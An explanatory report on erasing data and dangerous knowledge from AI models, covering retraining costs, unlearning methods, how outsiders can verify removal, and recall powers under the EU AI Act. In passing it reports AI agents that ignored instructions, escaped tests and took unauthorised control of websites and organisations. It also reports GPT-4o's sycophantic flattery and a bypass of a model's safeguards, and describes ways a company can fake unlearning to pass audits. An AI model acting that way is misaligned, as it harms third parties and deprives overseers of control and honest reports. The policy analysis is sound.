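A 58-day training run exceeds the GDPR's one-month limit for answering an erasure request. It fits within the extended three-month limit only if the developer starts within about 33 days of the request and needs no time afterwards for further training and tests.

Other people will make requests after that run has begun. The developer would have to start a new run every 33 days to meet the three-month limit for all of them by retraining. Those 11 runs a year would cost about $1.5 billion, and because they would overlap, the developer would often need 100,000 chips. No authority is likely to call this proportionate for a handful of addresses. CNIL instead lets developers retrain periodically and use a filter in the meantime.

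How long people then wait depends on how often the developer pretrains a new model, which is hard to tell from outside. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists leading models with their release dates, developers and scores, but not which came from a new pretraining run. It notes that progress sped up in 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and usually comes after pretraining. A company can therefore release several models in a row from the same pretrained base, and an address that the base memorised may survive in all of them.

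A promise to leave someone out of "the next model" is therefore too vague. The company should promise to leave the person out of the next pretraining run and say when it expects to release a model based on that run. It should also say whether the new model will learn from older ones. Beam's developers, for instance, trained two "teacher" models from the same pretrained base and then merged their abilities into the final model. A teacher that memorised the woman's address might pass it on, although nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

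### Repeating only part of the training

Partial retraining resumes from a copy saved before the troublesome page came up. If that was at a random point in the training, the developer has to repeat half of it on average. If the address was on several pages, the first of them determines how far back the developer must go. With m pages at random points, the expected share to repeat is

m / (m + 1)

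which is 91% for ten pages. For web data, then, partial retraining usually saves little.

Retraining from a checkpoint saved before the unwanted data was added avoids far more repeated work when that data came in late. In the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, the final stage of pretraining used 50 billion of the 550 billion tokens, so a developer that needed to remove something from that stage alone would repeat about 9% of the training. Removing customer records added during fine-tuning would take even less retraining. A developer that expects erasure requests for certain data can prepare by training on that data last.

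Another approach is to split the data in advance. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule and Chandrasekaran, 2019) describes a scheme called SISA, in which the developer divides the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers. To delete a document, the developer retrains only the model whose part contained it. This truly removes the document because it had no influence on the other models.

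The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. A request has a 1/S chance of falling in any given part, so after k scattered requests, each for one document, a part has escaped them all with a probability of (1 − 1/S)^k. The expected share of the system to retrain is therefore

1 − (1 − 1/S)^k

If the system is split into 20 parts, one request means retraining 5% of it, ten requests mean about 40%, and fifty mean about 92%. Removing the woman's address from ten scattered pages would alone mean retraining about 40%.

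Experiments on small models show the same pattern. *IDSISA* (2026) reports that in tests on images, SISA retraining time rose from 147 to 927 minutes as single-deletion requests accumulated. Bourtoule and Chandrasekaran reported that SISA made retraining only 1.36 times faster for a large image-recognition task. They suggest that if developers can predict who will ask for deletion, they should group those people's data together so that the requests affect fewer parts.

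More parts would help too. With 1,000 parts, fifty requests mean retraining only about 5% of the system, but each model learns from only a thousandth of the data. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026) tested the effect of adding parts on a small dataset about forests. Going from 5 parts to 200 cut the time to retrain one part from 3.4 seconds to 0.03, while accuracy fell from 72.0% to 70.6%. A language model would probably lose much more accuracy, because it needs an enormous range of text to become fluent and knowledgeable.

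*DP2Unlearning* (2025) calls SISA impractical for large language models, partly because the company would have to store all the separate models and run every one for each answer. The survey *SoK* (2026) agrees that the trade-off limits SISA as models and datasets grow.

### Designs with removable weights

Newer designs keep one model but confine chosen knowledge to weights that the developer can later delete. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) apply this to whole datasets. They train a shared model on public web text, freeze it, and let each data owner train an additional module on its own collection, such as news articles or computer code. Removing a module removes that collection's influence without retraining. The researchers built such models with up to 37 billion weights. This would suit a publisher whose licence has run out, but not the woman, because an address from a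 public website would be in the shared part, which nobody can remove.

Roland and colleagues sort the training data by subject. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each restricted subject and trains it on texts about that subject. They tested it on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language in a model with 800 million weights. With a module switched off, the model did about as badly on that subject as a model trained without those texts. Brief further training restored little more of the ability than it did in the model trained without the texts.

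GRAM produced five versions of a model with different permitted subjects in one training run, while filtering needed five runs. A company could offer a version with virology to vaccine researchers and one without it to everyone else, without paying to train two models. GRAM also worked better when labels were missing. With half the data unlabelled, its performance on the restricted subjects matched that of an ordinary model after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering. Roland and colleagues found similar patterns in models with up to 5 billion weights, but they do not know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a base model into a chatbot.

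Shilov and colleagues used a related method to confine biology knowledge to a few removable weights in a model trained on Wikipedia. The method slowed the learning of other subjects by 6%, which would add about $8 million to the cost of the largest run in the table. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology text to restore the removed knowledge. That is as many as after the strictest filtering and seven times as many as after RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations. The result is promising, but the model was very small, with only 254 million weights.

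These methods require a developer to decide before training what it may later want to remove. That is reasonable for virology, but a developer can't know in advance who will complain that a model has learned their address. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) offers a partial solution, which is to give every repeated text its own small set of removable units. The method was tested in models with about a billion weights. A developer could then switch off the units for a page when someone complains. It would still have to find every page that contains the address, because a differently worded page would use different units.

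Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, try to add removable weights to models that others have already trained. Strictly speaking, this makes their method, REX, a post-hoc correction. It works on models made up of many small networks, called experts, of which only a few process each token. REX proceeds in four steps:

- It copies the experts that dangerous texts use more than ordinary texts do.
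- It trains the copies on dangerous texts and the original experts on ordinary ones, so that the dangerous knowledge in the originals fades.
- It deletes the copies.
- It applies a light round of RMU to what is left.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers to WMDP's biology questions, where guessing gives 25%.

| Model | Original | After REX | After REX and more training | After RMU | After RMU and more training |
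|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 32.4 | 42.8 | 44.1 | 78.3 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 29.6 | 55.0 | 37.4 | 82.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 33.6 | 41.3 | 29.2 | 60.8 |

Gemma 4 has 26 billion weights and Qwen3.5 has 35 billion, far more than the models in most of the other experiments. But the comparison after more training gives REX an advantage, because Jin and colleagues put the removable experts back before that training to absorb any dangerous knowledge, then took them out again afterwards. A company could do the same with its own model, but someone who downloads the public version has no such experts to put back. The figures therefore do not show how well the public version would resist training by that person.

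REX also weakens the model's other knowledge. It lowered Qwen3.5's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 82.4% to 77.2%. Most of the loss was in biology and health, which a medical student using the model would notice.

### When batched retraining is affordable

Retraining the largest model in the table for one person would cost $140 million. If the developer collected 10,000 requests first, retraining would cost $14,000 per request. If it was going to pretrain a new model anyway, the main added cost would be finding and removing the documents. O'Brien and colleagues used less than 1% of their training compute for filtering. At that rate, filtering for the largest run would cost at most $1.4 million, or $140 per request, plus the work of checking people's identities and complaints. Almost any developer that regularly pretrains new models can therefore afford batched retraining,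 so cost is a poor reason to leave a person's pages in the next dataset.

Batching can leave the person who complained waiting more than a year for a corrected model. If a developer pretrains once a year and the woman complains just after it has finalized the dataset, she waits a year for the next run to begin and another 58 days for it to finish, plus the time for later training and tests. During those 14 months or more, only a filter protects her, so an authority that accepts batching should set a date for the new model and require regular tests of the filter until then. If the weights are open, no filter protects her from people who run their own copies.

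When a model has dangerous knowledge, the public is at risk until a replacement is ready. A year may be too long to wait if the model helps novices make a weapon, and potential victims shouldn't have to rely on a filter that attackers are trying to break. The company would have to restrict access or withdraw the model in the meantime, which shifts much of the burden to the company and its customers.

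Batching is unnecessary for small models. Under the assumptions in the cost table, an insurer whose model was the size of those trained by O'Brien and colleagues could retrain it from scratch every month for less than $400,000 a year. If the unwanted records were added during fine-tuning, retraining would cost a fraction of that. The claimant whose settlement leaked from such a model has a strong case for retraining within the GDPR's ordinary one-month limit.

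## How an outsider could check that a correction was made

Suppose the insurer tells the claimant that it has retrained its model without his file. He can ask the model about his settlement again, but he cannot see the weights or the training data. If the model refuses to answer, the insurer may have only added a filter to the old model. A court could order the insurer to hand over documents, and a regulator might also obtain the weights, but the evidence would still come from the company under investigation. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, assumes that a dishonest company can manipulate its training data, alter its logs, or train the final model further until it passes the check.

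If an order requires only suppression, a tester can check compliance directly from the model's answers, but those answers are just indirect evidence of removal.

### Asking the same question many times

The simplest test is to ask the chatbot a question n times and count the bad answers. If each answer is bad with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of getting n clean answers is (1 − p)^n. The tester wants the largest p that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time:

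(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A tester who sees no bad answer can say with 95% confidence that the rate of bad answers is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean answers about the schoolteacher, the chatbot might still call him a fraudster once in every 1,000 answers. That rate may be acceptable for a man whom strangers look up 50 times a year, but it would mean 1,000 false accusations against a politician whom people ask about a million times. If one of the 3,000 answers is bad, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 1 in 630.

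The tester should start a new conversation for each question and use the product's normal settings. With randomness switched off, the chatbot may give the same answer 3,000 times, which amounts to one try.

The limit applies only to the wordings tested. A tester can draw questions at random from those that real users ask, but the failure rate may be low on average and still high in a small group. If 1% of the questions are in Spanish, the overall rate could be 1 in 1,000 even if one in ten Spanish answers contains a false accusation. Establishing the same limit for Spanish takes 3,000 questions in Spanish.

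An average rate is little use for checking whether a model still gives out dangerous knowledge, because someone who wants instructions for a toxic gas will keep rewording the request and needs only one good answer. The test therefore has to involve skilled people trying to get such instructions.

A model's answers can mislead an outsider about whether data was removed. Grasshoff and colleagues warn that people who can only question a model may wrongly conclude that it does not store their data. A model retrained without a detail, such as the claimant's settlement, may still infer it from other data, as *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes, so its answers can wrongly suggest that the detail was never removed.

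A company can also fake a model's answers. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) presents a deception for image classifiers that changes the model's outputs for the images it was supposed to have forgotten, but leaves intact the internal processing learned from them. The deception passed tests based on outputs about 97% of the time. Such a change would be fraud under an order for removal, though it might be a legitimate fix under an order for suppression.

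### Guessing whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference is a statistical guess at whether a model was trained on a particular record. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they were trained on, but they also give high probabilities to common phrases. The strongest tests therefore involve training many reference models, some with the record and some without, and checking which group the model being tested resembles.

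Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used one of the strongest tests for whether a text was in the training data on language models with up to 1 billion weights. The test did better than chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. This means that, given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the test picks the training text less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. That is much too weak to decide whether a developer removed one woman's page, but the test might reveal a pattern across thousands of records that a developer claims to have removed together.

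A filter that singles out one name can expose the person who asked for it, and Tiwary and colleagues note that evidence of deletion can do the same. According to Grasshoff and colleagues, attackers in some studies reconstructed deleted data by querying a model before and after unlearning. Testers who compare the two versions should therefore work confidentially.

### Comparing the model with another model

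The most direct way to test whether a record has been removed from a model is to compare the model with one retrained without the record. This is rarely practical for a large model, but an authority could pay to do it for a model as small as the insurer's.

Testing unlearning on planted details, such as invented addresses, provides a partial check. The test requires control over the training data, as Grasshoff and colleagues point out, and its result can depend on which details and prompts the testers choose. It shows how well a developer's method works in general, but not what happened to the woman's address.

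Comparing the corrected model with its predecessor takes fewer resources. Tiwary and colleagues calculate how much less probability the new model gives each word of the deleted text than the old model did, and compare this with the change for text that the developer kept. In their proposal, the company does the calculation, so an outsider would have to repeat it. It is also easy to train a model to score well on this measure. Three of the eleven unlearning methods mostly failed it, so the researchers trained those models further with the measure as the target. They aimed to make each word of the deleted text about 400 times less likely than before, and the scores rose sharply. A good score therefore proves that the model's probabilities changed, but it doesn't prove that the text's influence is gone.

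Zhou and colleagues look for changes inside the model instead. Their tester runs the deleted images and a matched set of retained images through both versions of the model, then uses four measures of how far the activations have moved. Since any update moves some activations, the tester shuffles images between the two groups many times to see how large a difference chance would produce. The tester accepts the claim only if at least two of the four measures show a clearly larger change for the deleted images. This test rejected more than 99% of the deceptive submissions and was right in 95% to 99% of all cases.

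The results cover only image classifiers, and the method assumes that the system reports the activations of the submitted model faithfully. A large change also doesn't prove that the new model matches a retrained one. Both comparisons need the old model, so an authority loses some of its best evidence if it has the old model destroyed too early.

### Why the weights alone cannot prove deletion

A regulator who obtains the weights cannot tell from them whether the developer trained the model on a particular record. Thudi, Jia and colleagues showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) that training with or without that record can produce the same weights.

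The reason is that developers train models on batches of examples. Each example pushes the weights in some direction, and the algorithm applies the average:

w(new) = w(old) − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_b) / b

Here g₁ to g_b are the pushes from the b examples in the batch, and η sets the step size. Suppose a model has a single weight and trains on two pages at a time. If the woman's page pushes by 3 and the other page by 1, the average is 2. Two different pages that each push by 2 would give the same average and the same new weight.

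A developer that still has the log of its original training run could replace the first pair there with the second. If it did so at every step that used the woman's page, the log would match a run without that page, but the final weights would be unchanged. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

They tested it on a small model that reads handwritten digits. For each training step that had used a chosen image, they drew random batches without that image and kept the one that best reproduced the step. With 1,000 images in each batch, the distance between the reproduced weights and the logged ones was about one millionth. They also proved that, under certain assumptions about the data, the probability of finding close enough substitutes approaches 100% as batches grow. They concluded that an auditor can check only whether the developer followed a particular procedure, not whether the resulting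 weights have "unlearned" something.

Forging may be harder in practice. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) cites work that found exact forging unrealistic because tiny rounding errors grow during training. But different chips round numbers differently, so auditors usually have to accept small errors. Thudi and colleagues also did not test language models, and handwritten digits resemble one another far more than a page with a rare address resembles other pages.

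The weights are still useful evidence. With them, a tester can query the model without its filters, try to recover the deleted material through further training, and check whether the developer has changed the model at all. If the weights are identical to the old ones, a claim of retraining from a new random start is not credible. A court may also accept good evidence that falls short of mathematical proof.

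### Checking training logs and dataset records

Dataset records let an auditor search for the woman's address in the data the developer claims to have used. A training log lets the auditor repeat parts of the run by loading a saved copy of the model, training it on the next batch listed, and comparing the result with the next saved copy.

Random checks work well against widespread fraud. If 1% of the logged steps are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But if the woman's page affected only 10 steps out of a million, 300 checks have about a 0.3% chance of including any of them. Even if a check did include one, repeating the step would reveal almost nothing if the developer had forged it well.

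Repeating every logged step may not be enough either. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, showed that a dishonest developer can retrain without the deleted records while choosing batches from the remaining data that imitate their effect. The log is accurate because the developer did use every batch in it. The same approach defeated tests in which people had planted marked records in advance.

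An authority could make this harder by not letting the developer choose the batches. The developer would first submit a digital fingerprint of the dataset, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The auditor would then supply a random number that sets the order of the documents. The developer could still add documents that resemble the deleted ones, so the auditor would also have to ask where new data came from.

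No log can show that the developer declared everything. The developer might have trained on an undeclared dataset, or used the old model as a teacher for the new one without saying so.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data or weights involved. A company could in principle prove that every training step used only documents from a declared dataset, and that the dataset did not contain the woman's page. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies this idea to unlearning and includes a defence against forged batches.

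The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares its own system with earlier ones. The table gives its figures and those from *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which covers only training that adds small modules to a language model.

| System | What the company proves | Model size | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT | Training of a simple statistical model | 1,000 weights | 10 minutes, after an hour of preparation |
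| Confidential-DPproof | Training with a privacy guarantee | 41,000 weights | 100 hours |
| ZKAudit | One training step of an image model | 3.5 million weights | 5.5 minutes |
| Kaizen | One training step of an image model | 10.1 million weights | 15 minutes |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | One step of training for small added modules | Only the modules change | 17 to 31 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | One test score of a finished language model | Up to 13 billion weights | About 2 minutes |

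At Kaizen's speed, proving 100,000 training steps would take about 2.8 years, even for a model with less than a six-hundredth as many weights as the models O'Brien and colleagues trained. That is too slow to prove the pretraining of commercial language models at present. Proving fine-tuning with small modules is more realistic, since 10,000 steps would take two to four days, and an auditor could check the final proof on a laptop in about a fifth of a second. This could suit a company that added customer records in such a module and later retrained it without one customer's records.

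zkLLMPoT handles much larger models because it does not prove how the company trained them. The company first commits to a set of weights, which means that it can no longer swap them for others. The auditor then chooses some text, and the company proves how well those weights predict it. An auditor could use this to check whether a model finds the woman's real address more likely than invented ones, without ever seeing the weights. The company could not adjust the model to the test, because it would not know the text in advance. However, a good score would not show which data the company had used, and Liang and colleagues calculated their times by adding up measurements of separate components.

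### Proofs from trusted hardware

Trusted hardware needs less computation, but the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer. These chips run a program in a protected area that even the machine's operating system cannot read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware also signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch, so an outsider can verify what is running.

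This slows a model very little once it is in use. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead of less than 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion. A regulator could therefore require a company to show that its chatbot runs the same model the testers examined.

Training is harder to protect. According to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), most widely available trusted hardware is in ordinary processors, not in the specialised AI chips that do most of the computation, so training a large model entirely on trusted hardware is often impractical. As a compromise, the paper proposes keeping the model and the records in the protected processor while ordinary AI chips do the heavy calculations, and having the processor repeat a random sample of them. With newer NVIDIA AI chips, the protected area also covers the chips and the links between them.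 *PAL*M* (2026) uses protected processors and AI chips together to certify how a developer prepared a dataset and trained a large generative model on it.

Even so, the developer usually controls the machines, and *PAL*M* cites an attack, TEE.fail, that broke this kind of protection by intercepting signals between the processor and its memory. The hardware also certifies only which files a program used. If the woman's address was in a newsletter that nobody found, the certificate would be genuine and the address would still be in the training data.

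### Whether retraining is easier to verify than unlearning

Retraining clearly removes the documents left out if the developer follows the procedure. It is hard to prove that the developer followed it throughout weeks of work on thousands of chips. To make a false claim, the developer would at least have to fake a lot of evidence, including chip usage records, electricity bills and saved copies of the model from each stage.

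Some approximate unlearning methods take only minutes, so an auditor with the old weights, the forget set and the code could repeat the procedure and compare the results. This would prove that the developer had run the method, but not that the method had removed anything. Grasshoff and colleagues found no standard way to verify removal.

Retraining is therefore easier to verify when the goal is removal, provided the developer kept good records and the auditor can inspect them. An authority that doubted the insurer could repeat the whole training run, because the insurer's model is small. Neither method has an advantage for suppression, since a tester can judge a filter, an unlearned model and a retrained one by asking the same questions, which are all the schoolteacher needs.

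### The access regulators now have

The European Commission can now obtain much of this evidence. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows it to evaluate general-purpose models, appoint independent experts and demand access to a model. PPC Land (2026) describes the purpose as checking whether a model meets its legal obligations or poses systemic risks. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which dates from 20 July 2026 and entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

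Under these rules, the Commission can request access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. It can inspect and modify the system's state while testing it, and request every level of access that the company's own employees have. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected to the employee-access standard in the draft because it would vary from company to company. The Commission kept it in the final text, which also requires the access to be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation.

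The Commission can also require a company to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, which helps keep their test questions secret.

Outside experts must be independent of the company. The Commission looks at shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. It can choose experts through an open call or appoint members of its scientific panel directly. It can reopen a closed case if the measures it requested prove ineffective or the company's information turns out to have been misleading. Article 93 gives it the power to restrict or recall a model.

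The rules do not specifically list training data or training logs, although employee-level access could include them. Access to the evidence that matters most for checking removal could therefore still be disputed. The Act also requires companies to publish a summary of their training content, but this is unlikely to show whether one woman's page was included.

Staff may be the tighter limit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models at the Commission's AI Office had 36 people just before its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with AI providers. An employee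 may be the only person outside management who knows that a company used an undeclared dataset.

With so few people, the Office can investigate a handful of serious cases, such as a model that helps novices make weapons, but not thousands of leaked addresses. PPC Land also reports that, for models on the market before August 2025, the powers apply only from August 2027. The woman would in any case take an erasure request to her national data protection authority, which has its own powers under the GDPR to demand information and inspect equipment.

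### What a checkable order would contain

An order that tells a company to "remove the claimant's data from the model" leaves open what would count as success. A court or regulator could make it checkable by including the following:

- **The aim.** The order states whether the company must remove particular documents, suppress certain answers, or do both. If a properly retrained model still guesses the claimant's settlement, the company has complied with the removal part but must still block the answer.
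- **A limit for bad answers.** For example, the company must keep the rate below 1 in 1,000 in each language it supports. An independent tester asks 3,000 secret questions per language, through the normal product and again with web search off, and repeats the test for each new version.
- **The documents to leave out.** The company lists every copy it found and describes how it searched. The auditor runs a separate search of the new dataset.
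- **Evidence fixed in advance.** Before retraining, the company submits a fingerprint of the dataset, and the auditor supplies the random number that sets the order of the documents. The company keeps its logs and saved copies of the model.
- **A match with the product.** The company submits a fingerprint of the new weights and shows, through trusted hardware or an inspection, that its product uses them.
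- **A date for deleting the old model.** The company keeps it under restricted access until the tester has finished the comparison, then deletes it. A senior officer confirms this under oath, because no test can show that a company has kept no copy.

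## Recall, withdrawal and the copies that remain

A developer can delete its own copy of a faulty model, but other people may already have downloaded the weights or built products on them. Similarly, a carmaker that discovers bad brakes can stop selling the car, but the cars it has already sold are still on the road.

Under the EU's AI Act, recall of an AI system can mean returning it to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. Withdrawal means preventing a system still in the supply chain from reaching the market. The Act defines neither term for AI models, although it lets the European Commission request both. The difference hardly matters for a model that runs only on the developer's servers, because switching off access achieves both, but it matters a great deal once someone else has the weights.

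### How a car recall works

Under US law, a carmaker that finds a safety defect must tell the regulator and the owners, then remedy the defect free of charge. It can repair the car, replace it, or refund the price minus depreciation, so owners have a remedy even when the defect can't be repaired.

Many car recalls do not require a visit to a garage. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States, because its Autopilot driver-assistance system did too little to keep drivers attentive. It sent the cars a software update with more warnings and checks. In April 2024 the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened an inquiry into whether the update had fixed the defect, after some cars that had received it crashed. Part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it.

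A developer that adds a filter to its chatbot does much the same as Tesla did, so a recall in this sense still allows the developer to correct the model while it is in use. The Autopilot defect also resembles a common fault in chatbots, because both products do too little to prevent foreseeable misuse. An AI regulator could follow the American example by treating the fix as provisional and watching for further incidents.

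The comparison fails for published weights. Every car has an identification number, and Tesla could see which cars had installed the update. A developer that has published a model's weights usually does not know who has them and cannot send those people an update they have not asked for.

### Article 93 of the AI Act

The Commission's recall power covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. According to the text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* page, the Commission may ask a provider, "where necessary and appropriate", to do any of the following:

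- comply with its basic duties under the Act, which include documenting the model and having a copyright policy;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about one at EU level;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The Commission can enforce these requests by fining providers that ignore them. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, a German article on the Commission's threat to recall models.

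Before requesting a measure, the Commission's AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the provider's promises binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. This is probably the most likely outcome for a large company, because the product stays available and the Commission doesn't have to design a technical remedy. But it reduces the risk only if the promised measures work. For example, a company could promise to train its model not to attack other computers, and the training might hold only in situations like those it covered.

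The Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model whether or not the model can be fixed. Article 93 does not expressly require an evaluation first, or specify what the provider must show before the model can return to the market. The provider would need to know whether a filter would be enough or it had to retrain the model. Without stated conditions, the provider and the Commission would have to negotiate them while customers waited.

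### The Commission's first enforcement steps

The Commission has been able to enforce Article 93 since 2 August 2026, but its first steps were requests for information. The AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen reports that they went to more than 30 providers, mostly companies that were not already in informal contact with the Office.

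The threat of recall followed a series of incidents with AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. In May, thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received OpenAI's incident report, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). On 11 September, researchers described another attack in May, in which OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, a service that distributes software. When a journalist asked the Commission that day whether the AI Act gave it any means to respond, its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

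In October the Commission then pressed OpenAI for more information about its attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and Anthropic about a model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

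As of 24 November, the Commission was still gathering information and had announced no restriction, withdrawal or recall. Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers had urged EU leaders to use every available measure, including removal from the market. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable.

Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 93 lets the Commission control what a company supplies to the market, but some of the agents escaped from tests, which can happen before a company has sold the model to anyone. Withdrawing a model from customers would not stop the developer's own staff from running it. For this kind of harm, an authority would need the power to stop or restrict the developer's internal use, and it is unclear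 whether Article 93 provides it.

Even a clear power to recall depends on the Commission hearing about faults. Car regulators have an advantage here because crashes are hard to hide. The Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay, but a Commission spokesperson said OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The article adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

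### Shutdown powers in the United States

American lawmakers have proposed powers over dangerous models, mostly to block their release or require a way to shut them down. California's legislature passed the best-known bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to promptly shut down training, the model itself and versions derived from it, but only where these were under the developer's control. It therefore excluded copies that others had downloaded, which the developer could not shut down.

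US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would bar companies from releasing the most advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Such a rule is better suited to open weights than any recall because it applies before anyone has a copy.

The US government has already forced models off the market without such a law. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the government used export controls to order the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not call for a general shutdown. But Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for everyone, because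 it could not check its users' nationality in real time.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that a narrow bypass should not be grounds for "recalling a commercial model" with hundreds of millions of users. It argued that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases, since no developer can prevent every bypass. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making this argument, but its later tests support the complaint about proportionality, because several weaker models, including some from other companies, found the same vulnerabilities.

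The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access the next day. Users had been without Fable 5 for 19 days, and those who reached it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services waited longer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the fix as a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

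Withdrawing Fable 5 left every user without the model for almost three weeks, but gave Anthropic time to build a filter. Anthropic describes no retraining of the model itself, so the filter suppressed the problem without removing it from the model. US officials had told the company that they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns, according to Fortune (2026). They therefore assumed that a fix was possible. If Anthropic had found none, the government would have had to choose between accepting the risk and keeping the model unavailable indefinitely.

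OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral also signed a French-led pledge in November 2026 that includes shutdown mechanisms, but the safety group CeSIA said the pledge lacks effective means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The table compares what happens under each rule when nobody can fix the fault.

| Rule | What the company must do | If no fix exists |
|---|---|---|
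| US car safety law | Repair, replace or refund | It replaces the car or refunds the owner |
| Article 93: mitigation or binding commitments | Reduce the risk by agreed or requested measures | The Commission has to use a stronger measure |
| Article 93: restriction, withdrawal or recall | Limit or end access to the model | The model can stay off the market, with no set conditions for its return |
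| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Be able to shut the model down | It shuts down the copies it controls |
| US directive on Fable 5 | Cut off foreign nationals | The restriction continues until the government lifts it |

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's reversal of an update in April 2025 shows how fast a developer can act when it controls every copy of a model. On Friday 25 April, the company finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

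By Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which it says reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Free users got it back first. The faulty version had therefore been in general use for about four days.

To roll back the update, OpenAI needed the old version's weights, the software to run them and enough chips to move all its users across. It did not need to know what had gone wrong. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early view was that together they had made the model more prone to flattery. The company was still investigating after the rollback.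 Editing the model or training it further would have been less safe at that point, because both require some idea of what to change.

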